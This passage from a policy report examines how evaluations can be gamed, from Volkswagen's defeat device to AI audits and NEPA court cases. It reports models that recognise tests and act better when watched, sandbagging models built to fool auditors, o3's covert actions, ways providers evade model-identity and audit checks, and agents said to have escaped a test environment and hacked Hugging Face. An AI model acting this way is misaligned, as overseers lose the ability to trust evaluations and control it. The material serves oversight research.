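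The certificates were therefore accurate in that the cars met the limit on the rollers, but they were worthless as evidence of emissions on the road, where people breathe the exhaust. An auditor who checked the laboratory's instruments, staff and logs would have found nothing wrong, and repeating the test there would have produced another pass. Examiners rigged the dictation test and the Louisiana registrars' tests, but here the examiners were honest and Volkswagen fixed the result.

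### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions in ordinary driving. A slide presentation by the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019), lists the award as about $69,000, against a proposed budget of about $194,000. Magzter's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*, a magazine article, reports that the team could not find any diesel cars to test in West Virginia, so they went to California. There they could also use the state regulator's rollers, and they tested three cars between February and April 2013.

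For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues first scanned each car for fault codes and found none. They then fitted it with portable instruments and drove it over five routes covering highways, city streets and a mountain road. The regulator's laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers. The researchers called the cars A, B and C in the report, and the university later identified them in its slides.

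| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

The Jetta thus emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as on the rollers. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit.

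A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating, as the BMW's result on the mountain road suggests. Carder, one of the researchers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by road results three or four times higher than laboratory ones. He said a factor of 20 indicated that the car was controlling its emissions differently, but he could not say whether the carmaker and regulators had already agreed to this.

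Thompson and colleagues could rule out some innocent explanations. Diesel cars usually emit more when the engine is cold, but the road tests started with warm engines, so emissions on the road should have been lower, if anything. The Passat also met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, so its emissions controls could work.

The road tests showed that two cars polluted far more outside the laboratory, but it took regulators with the power to demand an answer to find out why. Under pressure from the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), Volkswagen admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that the notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, and that California sent the company a separate compliance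 letter. About 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

Dirty cars had passed the required test for about seven model years, and the notice came more than two years after the road tests. According to the university's slides, "serendipity played a major role". No law had required anyone to measure the cars' exhaust on the road. The road tests were a back-check, like the ones in Gujarat, but they worked because they changed the conditions of the first measurement instead of repeating them.

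### Meta's experimental version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Its launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version". LMArena runs a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a deeplearning.ai news item, the experimental version reached second place but was not the one people could download.

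After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena also ranked the version Meta released, which placed below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

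LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena changed its policies as a result. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. But Meta had not said that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

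No law required Meta to enter the ranking, so this was not sham compliance. But a developer could do the same thing in a required evaluation by giving the evaluator a cautious version of its model and selling a bolder one. Outsiders caught the discrepancy in Llama 4 within days because they could download the released model and try it. Most leading companies do not release their models for download.

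A developer can also get a flattering result without swapping anything, by training many versions with legitimate methods and releasing whichever does best on the audit. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that such selection can escape most levels of audit. Even an auditor who retrains the model from the same code and data would reproduce the chosen version and see nothing wrong. The paper suggests that developers register their plans for choosing a model in advance, so that auditors can check whether they followed them.

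### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Suppose that an evaluator tested a model in March, and the company now sells access to a model of the same name. The evaluator can't see inside either one and has only their answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this situation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer says little. The tester therefore sends the same prompts to both interfaces several times and counts, for each pair of answers to a prompt, the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance between the two interfaces is then:

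distance = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both interfaces serve the same model, answers from different sets should be as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance should be close to zero. To estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets at random and recalculate the distance.

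With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published. If the false-alarm rate was 5%, as in their simulations, the test would wrongly flag only one or two of the 31. Providers often compress a model to save money, or make mistakes when they set it up, so a difference is not necessarily deliberate deception.

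Unofficial resellers look worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 interfaces from three of them, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official interface but only about 37% through the resellers. Its harmfulness score was below the official one through some resellers and nearly double it through others. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch does not prove intent. They also found that 187 research papers had used such services, so some researchers may have published safety results for a model they never tested.

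Substitution is harder to detect when the provider does it only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive method, which measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest differences in settings tend to make all the answers slightly more or less surprising, so the method corrects for that shift before counting the individual answers that still look wrong. When a provider replaced 10% of answers, the method used 200 requests and caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases tested. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of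 26 honest interfaces. But the method never caught the provider in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served on the developer's own platform. This failure is worrying because a developer that wanted to swap models after an evaluation would have many closely related models to choose from.

The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, which an outside auditor of a secret model will not have. Gao and colleagues' test needs only two sets of answers, so a regulator could instead keep the answers from the original evaluation and compare later answers with them.

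A provider that recognises the auditor's prompts can defeat many of these tests by answering those prompts with the genuine model and all others with a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to limit this problem by combining evidence from many prompts, so that a few unrecognised ones can still expose the provider. Cai and colleagues think special hardware offers the strongest protection. A secure area of the processor can certify which software and model are running, and it slowed the system by less than 3% in their trial with many simultaneous requests. The auditor then has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

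But none of this would have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. A secure processor would have correctly certified that the software was the same. Identity tests can detect a substituted model, but not a single model that behaves differently in testing and in use.

### Audits that a company can anticipate

Meta also prepared for an audit whose questions it knew. A Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents, carried by Carrier Management in December 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025), found that Japanese regulators had been searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta understood that they were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well it fought fraud. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*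 (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. This was cheaper than checking every advertiser.

The library's search results were accurate because the scams were gone, but regulators could learn little from them about scams they were not searching for. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Japan did not require Meta to verify its advertisers, and that Meta later used the same approach elsewhere. A former Meta fraud investigator called it "regulatory theatre". A Meta spokesperson rejected that description and said that the removals were part of genuine enforcement.

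Some theorists have worked out how far a company can go with this, usually by modelling a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and an auditor who checks whether it treats two groups equally. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor cannot detect manipulation if its only access is through an interface that the company controls. The company knows the questions and how the auditor will score the answers. If its honest answers would fail, it looks for a set that would pass and gives those instead. If no set would pass, every company fails whether or not its system is fair, and the audit is as uninformative as the dictation test. Asking more questions through the same interface does not help.

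Surprisingly few false answers may be enough. In the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, an unfair company has to change at least this many:

(true gap between the groups − permitted gap) × number of questions about the smaller group

If an audit has 400 questions, 200 about each group, and the gap exceeds the limit by one percentage point, this comes to 0.01 × 200 = 2.

Requiring a company to keep the answers its model gave in an audit does not solve the problem either. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that must keep those answers but may change how its model answers any other question afterwards. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the audit provides no information about its answers to other questions. In that case, no method of choosing the audit questions beats choosing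 them at random. Large modern models come close to this flexibility, so the paper recommends giving regulators more than the ability to ask questions.

The most useful remedy is a second source of evidence that the company does not control, such as the West Virginia team's instruments. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed in a simulation that 127 independent cross-checks, out of 750 total queries, detected manipulation 70% of the time, even though the second source was imperfect. The auditor must estimate how imperfect that source is without the company's help, because otherwise the company could pass off its manipulation as noise.

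Keeping parts of an audit secret also makes cheating harder. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that auditors need some expectation of what honest answers would look like, and that a company can cheat more easily if it receives all of the questions before answering any. Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose having the company answer many more questions than the auditor needs. The auditor then uses cryptography to read some of the answers without revealing which ones. A company that wanted to be sure of passing would have to falsify many more answers, which would make the cheating easier to catch.

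### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may be able to tell that someone is testing it, even if nobody built it to. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, attributes this ability to models' growing skill at reasoning about their own circumstances. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported models that speculated during evaluations about whether they were being tested.

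Recognising a test does no harm unless it changes how the model behaves. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model, researchers edited the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, then measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions it did not openly disclose. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when it suspected a test, but the suspicion explains only part of its good behaviour.

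A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, in which internal signals suggested the model was aware of being tested 6.5% of the time, but it said so only 0.8% of the time. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous version, the figures were 72% and 11%.

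The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misclassifies ordinary use as a test. A model that classified every interaction as a test would identify every evaluation correctly, but would have no basis for behaving differently with real users. Regulators should worry about a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves worse when it classifies an interaction as ordinary use.

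Volkswagen knew about its defeat device, but an AI developer may be as misled by its model's good behaviour as the regulator is. Searching the developer for incriminating instructions, like the circular that exposed the dictation test, might therefore turn up nothing, because nobody had decided the result. The result would still be fixed if the model behaved well in every test regardless of what it did elsewhere. A developer who knows that its model recognises tests, and reports the clean scores without saying so, is closer to Volkswagen's position.

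Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to be able to read a model's full reasoning, see its internal activity and suppress its awareness of being tested. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from more access. But someone who could only send prompts and read the replies could not have run the o3 experiment. O'Brien also recommends monitoring models after release, which is the nearest equivalent of measuring a car's exhaust on the road.

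### Two exercises with hidden faults

Researchers have tested auditors by giving them models with known faults. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, led by Samuel Marks, four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and did not find it.

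The UK AI Security Institute and its partners then set auditors a harder problem, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which would let a model with dangerous abilities pass a test for them. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were honest, and the other team had to work out which were which. The first team could make honest models look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, whereas nobody had prepared honest models to confuse the auditors in Anthropic's exercise.

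| | Practice game | Main game, first phase | Main game, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditors could do | Read transcripts and try different prompts | Also examine internal activity | Also train the models |
| Time | 40 person-hours | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Result | Missed one of two underperforming models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

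Tossing a coin for each model in the main game would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. After the first phase, the auditors were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was underperforming. They also wrote that they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models that were underperforming.

In the second phase, they exposed Cedar by training it on a single correct answer, after which its scores rose sharply. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion of the other underperforming model, partly because they ran out of time to train it on the relevant task.

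One team audited a handful of models that other experts had designed to fool it, so the exercise cannot provide a general error rate for auditors. Taylor and colleagues think models that underperform without being designed to could be easier or harder to catch. Still, these auditors were honest, had direct access to the models and knew that some might be underperforming. Evaluators who suspect nothing and have only a normal user's access should not expect to do better.

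Training on one correct answer from a test restored both underperforming models to full performance on that test. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it could not reliably identify the underperforming ones. This may not matter much to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do. Using the training this way would be like forcing a car to use its road settings before measuring the exhaust, without first proving that the manufacturer had cheated. However, evaluators need correct answers to train on, which they may not have for open-ended research tasks. And if a model underperforms on only one kind of task, training it on other kinds may not reveal the problem.

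### How much three missed faults prove

A regulator can also check an evaluator by planting models with known faults. An honest evaluator that catches such a fault 80% of the time has a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row, while one whose results are all rigged to pass is certain to miss all three. Three misses are therefore 125 times as likely from the rigged evaluator (1 ÷ 0.008).

How suspicious the regulator should be also depends on how suspicious it was beforehand. The last column of this table assumes that it initially saw a 10% chance that the evaluator was rigging its results:

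| Planted faults, all missed | Chance if honest | Chance if rigged | Probability of rigging afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 36% |
| 2 | 4% | 100% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 100% | 93% |

If the regulator had started from a 1% chance, three misses would raise it only to 56%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a punishment.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumed 80% detection rate. In each phase of the British exercise, honest auditors caught only one of the two underperforming models. If an honest evaluator's true detection rate is 50%, it will miss three planted faults in a row 12.5% of the time, and a regulator that initially saw a 10% chance of cheating should raise that to only about 47%. The regulator therefore needs to measure the detection rate first, using evaluators who have no reason to cheat.

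These figures also hold only if the misses are independent. An honest evaluator that lacks the right technique for one kind of fault will probably miss all three examples of it, so the regulator should plant faults of different kinds.

A dishonest evaluator may also recognise some of the planted models. Suppose it recognises half of them and examines those honestly, but passes everything else. It then misses each planted fault with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it catches at least one of the three about 78% of the time and may look honest. Planted models must therefore be hard to tell from real ones, which will take some effort if evaluators see only a few new models a year and read about most of them in the news.

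Auditors can plant questions to catch a dishonest developer in a similar way. Godinot and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that the auditor include some questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it has asked them through the public interface as an ordinary customer. If the developer falsifies *m* of its *n* answers, and each of *k* planted questions has a probability *q* of escaping recognition, then:

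chance of catching the developer = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m* ÷ *n*)^*k*

In the earlier example, the developer needed to change only 2 of 400 answers. Twenty planted questions, none of which it recognised, would catch it 9.5% of the time. If the developer didn't know which questions counted and so had to falsify a tenth of its answers, the same twenty would catch it 88% of the time. If it could recognise half of the planted questions, the rate would fall to 64%.

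## OpenAI's GPT-4o launch and the legal test for decisions made before an assessment

A regulator that plants faulty models can find out whether an evaluator reports faults, but not whether the developer would have acted on the report. A developer can commission an honest test of a model it has already decided to release. To detect this, an investigator needs to know when the developer committed to the release and when it learned the results.

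In 2024 OpenAI faced an accusation of this kind over GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. American courts had already considered similar accusations about a whale hunt, a highway and a release of captive falcons.

### One week of testing and a party

In the summer of 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping users build bioweapons. A year later the Washington Post, in a story that the Sun Journal reprinted, reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May 2024. Three people told the newspaper this anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

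The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* repeats one insider's statement that "We basically failed at the process." The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* reports that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, confirmed that the testing took one week and called this "just not the best way to do it".

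OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for employees. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, which quotes the reply, adds that the preparedness team member thought a week had been enough time. The two sides roughly agreed on the timetable but disagreed about whether it allowed enough time. None of these reports identifies a danger that the tests missed.

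OpenAI had made its promise voluntarily, so this was not a required evaluation and could not be sham compliance. The episode shows how a launch date can cut short the time for testing. A law that only required a test would not have prevented this, because OpenAI could have complied in the same week. But the episode is weak evidence of how the company would have behaved if a regulator could have punished it. The main question also remains open, because the tests did not stop the launch and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its leaders would have called it off after a bad result.

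Testing seems to have become even shorter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, when it used to give them months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. But one person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A one-week test is unlikely to find such dangers, even if the testers are honest.

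### The whale hunt that officials promised to support

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before going ahead with it. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant writes a short environmental assessment. The assessment leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", which lets the project proceed, or to a much longer environmental impact statement. Like the EU's AI Act, NEPA sets no pass mark. An agency may approve a harmful project as long as it takes a "hard look" at the harm before deciding, so judges have had to determine what counts as making the decision too early.

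The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, have a treaty right to hunt whales but stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. When the species recovered, they asked the federal government to help them get a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court decision, sets out what happened next:

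| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | An official told colleagues by e-mail that the agencies had agreed to support the hunt |
| 22 March 1996 | It signed a contract with the tribe, promising to request the quota and help manage the hunt |
| June 1996 | It requested the quota, then withdrew the request for lack of votes |
| 22 August 1997 | It published a draft assessment, after a lawyer for the hunt's opponents complained that there was none |
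| 13 October 1997 | It signed a new version of the contract |
| 17 October 1997 | It published the final assessment and found no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | It went to the commission's annual meeting, which approved a quota |

Two of the three judges ruled that the government had committed itself in March 1996, seventeen months before it published even a draft assessment. The contract made no exception for a bad result, so a finding of serious harm might have forced the government to break its agreement with the tribe. The judges thought it "highly likely" that this had slanted the assessment. They stressed that an agency may prefer a course of action, and say so, before it does the assessment. The government erred by making a firm promise instead of one conditional on the assessment.

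Judge Kleinfeld dissented, pointing out that his colleagues had found no flaw in the assessment itself. He also doubted that the commitment was irreversible, because the government still had to issue regulations before whaling could begin. He warned that if courts punished agencies for recording what they wanted, officials would stop writing it down and move their preferences into "the land of winks and nods". They could also choose assessors who were sure to agree with them.

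The first objection is weaker than it looks, since an assessment with a fixed result can still look sound on paper, as the Australian dictation sheets did. But the warning about winks and nods is serious for anyone who hopes to rely on documents. The Australian circular of 1927 survives because its author did not expect outsiders to read it.

The court ordered the government to suspend the contract and write a new assessment, and said that if the case came back, the government would have to prove that the second attempt was objective. Officials again decided against a full impact statement, and the Ninth Circuit again ruled against them in *Anderson v. Evans* because substantial questions remained about the hunt's effects. That ruling doesn't prove that the officials fixed the second assessment, since they may have honestly believed that hunting a few whales would not matter. But asking the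 same people to repeat a study is a poor way to find out whether they fixed the first one.

### A favourable finding with a delivery date

The evidence was even clearer in the case of a planned highway near Salt Lake City. Sandy City, one of the towns that wanted the road, hired a firm called Horrocks Engineers to draft the environmental assessment for the Federal Highway Administration. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), the firm's contract required it to distribute the assessment by 25 October 1999 and set a deadline of 25 February 2000 for the highway agency to sign a finding of no significant impact.

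The first deadline was ordinary project management, because a firm can deliver an assessment on time whatever it concludes. The second deadline specified the conclusion, so Horrocks could not have met its contract if it had found that a five-lane road through a public park would do significant damage.

The highway agency had not signed this contract, so the judges looked for evidence that it shared the commitment. Minutes show that on 12 October 1999, before it had formally received the assessment, the agency discussed when to issue the favourable finding. In August 2000 it asked for the finding, which was already written, to be removed from the document before it went out for public comment.

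The assessment was also visibly flawed, because it seriously considered only two options, building the road as proposed or not building it at all. A law firm working for the project's backers warned them about this in a memo. The highway agency received a copy and agreed with many of the criticisms, but did not fix the problems. The court ruled for the residents who had sued to stop construction. Utah's transport department complained that delay would be expensive, but the judges replied that the state had "jumped the gun" by signing contracts that assumed the outcome, and so was largely responsible for those costs.

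### Why a "done deal" was not enough

In 2010 the same court had to decide how much evidence a challenger needs. The US Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to release captive-bred falcons in New Mexico under a rule that gave them less protection than other endangered birds. The environmental group Forest Guardians said the service had made up its mind before its assessment. The group had internal e-mails in which a service biologist called the rule "a done deal."

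In *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010), the Tenth Circuit rejected the challenge. It held that predetermination occurs only if an agency, before completing the assessment, "irreversibly and irretrievably" commits itself to a plan that depends on a particular result. The biologist had no power to commit the service to anything. The service had also signed a grant agreement with the breeder before the assessment was complete, but the agreement allowed for either outcome. If the rule failed, the breeder would continue with research, captive breeding and contacting landowners.

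Spending money early does not necessarily amount to commitment either. ELR's *WildWest Inst. v. Bull* (2006) summarises a case in which the US Forest Service spent $208,000 and marked trees for cutting before its formal decision on a logging project. The court thought the service could still have changed its mind. On the other hand, the *Forest Guardians* judges cited with approval a case in which an agency had given hunters fourteen permits to kill mute swans before it finished assessing whether to allow the killing.

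Courts also disagree about which documents to look at. In 2005, another federal appeals court declined to read the US Navy's internal e-mails, arguing that judges should examine the study and avoid "psychoanalyzing" the agency. The *Forest Guardians* court did read the internal e-mails in its case, because it was not confident that bias would always show in the finished study.

The US Supreme Court has since made NEPA challenges harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference. The earlier test probably survives, because the case was not about predetermination. But the Court also said judges need not overturn an approval because of a flawed study unless there is reason to think a better study might have led the agency to refuse. Taken literally, this could help an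 agency that had already made up its mind, since no study would have changed its decision.

### Which dates would count in an AI release

NEPA binds only federal agencies, so nobody could have used it against OpenAI over GPT-4o, but the courts' reasoning is still a useful guide to reading a company's records. The launch date and the party invitations would fall far short of proving predetermination under the *Forest Guardians* standard, because a company can postpone a launch and cancel a party, even if doing so is somewhat embarrassing.

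A planned launch date is also weak evidence because almost every product has one. A finished conclusion written before the tests is stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 95% of honestly tested models and all models with fixed results have a planned launch date before testing ends. Finding such a date then multiplies the odds of a fixed result by only about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95). Suppose also that 5% of honest companies and half of dishonest ones would write a conclusion before the tests. Finding that document multiplies the odds by ten.

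| Record | Compatible with an honest test | Suggests commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | A target that managers have moved before because of test results | A date that managers keep after testers say they cannot finish by then |
| Customer contract | Delivery depends on the safety evaluation | Penalties for late delivery, with no exception for a bad result |
| Draft safety report | A template with the results and conclusion left blank | A finished conclusion dated before the tests ended |
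| Danger threshold | The company changes it before testing and explains why | The company raises it after a score has crossed the old one |

Contracts are the closest parallel to the whaling case. As a remedy, a developer can add a sentence making delivery conditional on the evaluation, and an auditor can check for it in a few minutes. Draft reports are harder to judge, because an organised team may write parts of a report early for innocent reasons. The highway agency's finding was suspicious because it already stated the conclusion and because officials wanted to keep it from the public.

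A changed threshold can be the hardest to interpret, because experience with a model sometimes shows that a threshold was badly chosen. An auditor would want to know whether anyone had proposed the change before the unfavorable score appeared, and whether the company has ever changed a threshold in a way that made a release harder.

Regulators should require less proof than courts do, though. A judge who finds predetermination throws out a government decision, so courts have good reason to demand proof of an irreversible commitment. A regulator who orders a model retested risks much less, so an e-mail calling the release "a done deal" would be enough to justify a retest.

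### Alleged breaches of California's SB 53

California has required the largest AI developers to have written safety rules since the start of 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law doesn't say what the framework must require. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," says Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

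The Midas Project made its first allegation in February 2026, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The group argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by hiding its true abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread its framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

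OpenAI published that clarification at launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had always understood its rule that way or chose the convenient meaning when it needed one. Few people could have objected if OpenAI had published its reading before it rated the model. An internal document from before the rating could settle the question in OpenAI's favour.

A similar question arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics told Fortune (2026) that an internal model appeared to have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which OpenAI's framework required safeguards before development could continue. OpenAI later gave that rating to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. To judge whether the rating came late, an auditor would need to know when staff first saw results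 that met the definition of "Critical".

The Midas Project's September allegations are more straightforward. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control.

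If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it skipped a required step, which is different from sham compliance, and a procedural audit would catch the omission by checking for the tiers. If OpenAI assigned tiers but did not disclose them, an auditor would need to see them and their dates. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on these allegations, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies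 and going ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, which the state has yet to prove.

OpenAI has meanwhile added more internal checks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company now reviews a model before staff may use it and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. Each review should leave a dated record of what the reviewers knew. But whoever writes a safety case knows which conclusion the company would like, much as Horrocks did, and it is hard to tell whether a review is more than a formality if it has never delayed anything.

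Records held by outsiders are harder to rewrite later. OpenAI says outside assessors reviewed its methods for the gpt-oss models, and those assessors can confirm what they advised and when.

### Why this evidence usually comes from insiders

The opponents of the whale hunt could reconstruct its timetable because they were suing a government. Officials gave the court 172 documents, and the opponents learned of others through a freedom of information request. But the government blacked out parts of 17 documents, and the trial judge allowed this. Freedom of information law does not cover a private AI company's files.

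A regulator can issue subpoenas, but it has to know what to ask for. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An employee who was at the meeting can tell an investigator that a draft conclusion exists, who wrote it and when. Without the three people who spoke to the Washington Post, outsiders would probably never have learned that the party invitations went out before the tests began.

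The position of such employees came into public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the news broke on 1 October, the three published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

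Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

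Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can breach a confidentiality rule with good motives. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the letter's other complaint, that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, may be justified, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't know what they can still safely tell an evaluator.

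SB 53 gives some protection to employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. These recipients do not include independent evaluators such as METR, although an evaluator may be the first to notice that the dates in a safety report are inconsistent.

Insiders can also be wrong about what their employer has decided. The agency biologist who complained that the falcon rule was a done deal was sincere, but did not see, or did not mention, that the grant agreement allowed for either outcome. An engineer who reports that a launch "is happening whatever the tests say" may be repeating a manager's boast. Such testimony is most useful when it leads to a dated document signed by someone with authority, so that an investigator can compare that date with the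 date of the test.

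## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

When the law makes a company publish its test results, outsiders should be able to examine them without an insider's help. A New York City law has required the publication of bias audit results for some hiring software since July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. State auditors have since audited the city's enforcement, so there is evidence about both the required evaluations and the agency that was supposed to check them.

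### What Local Law 144 requires

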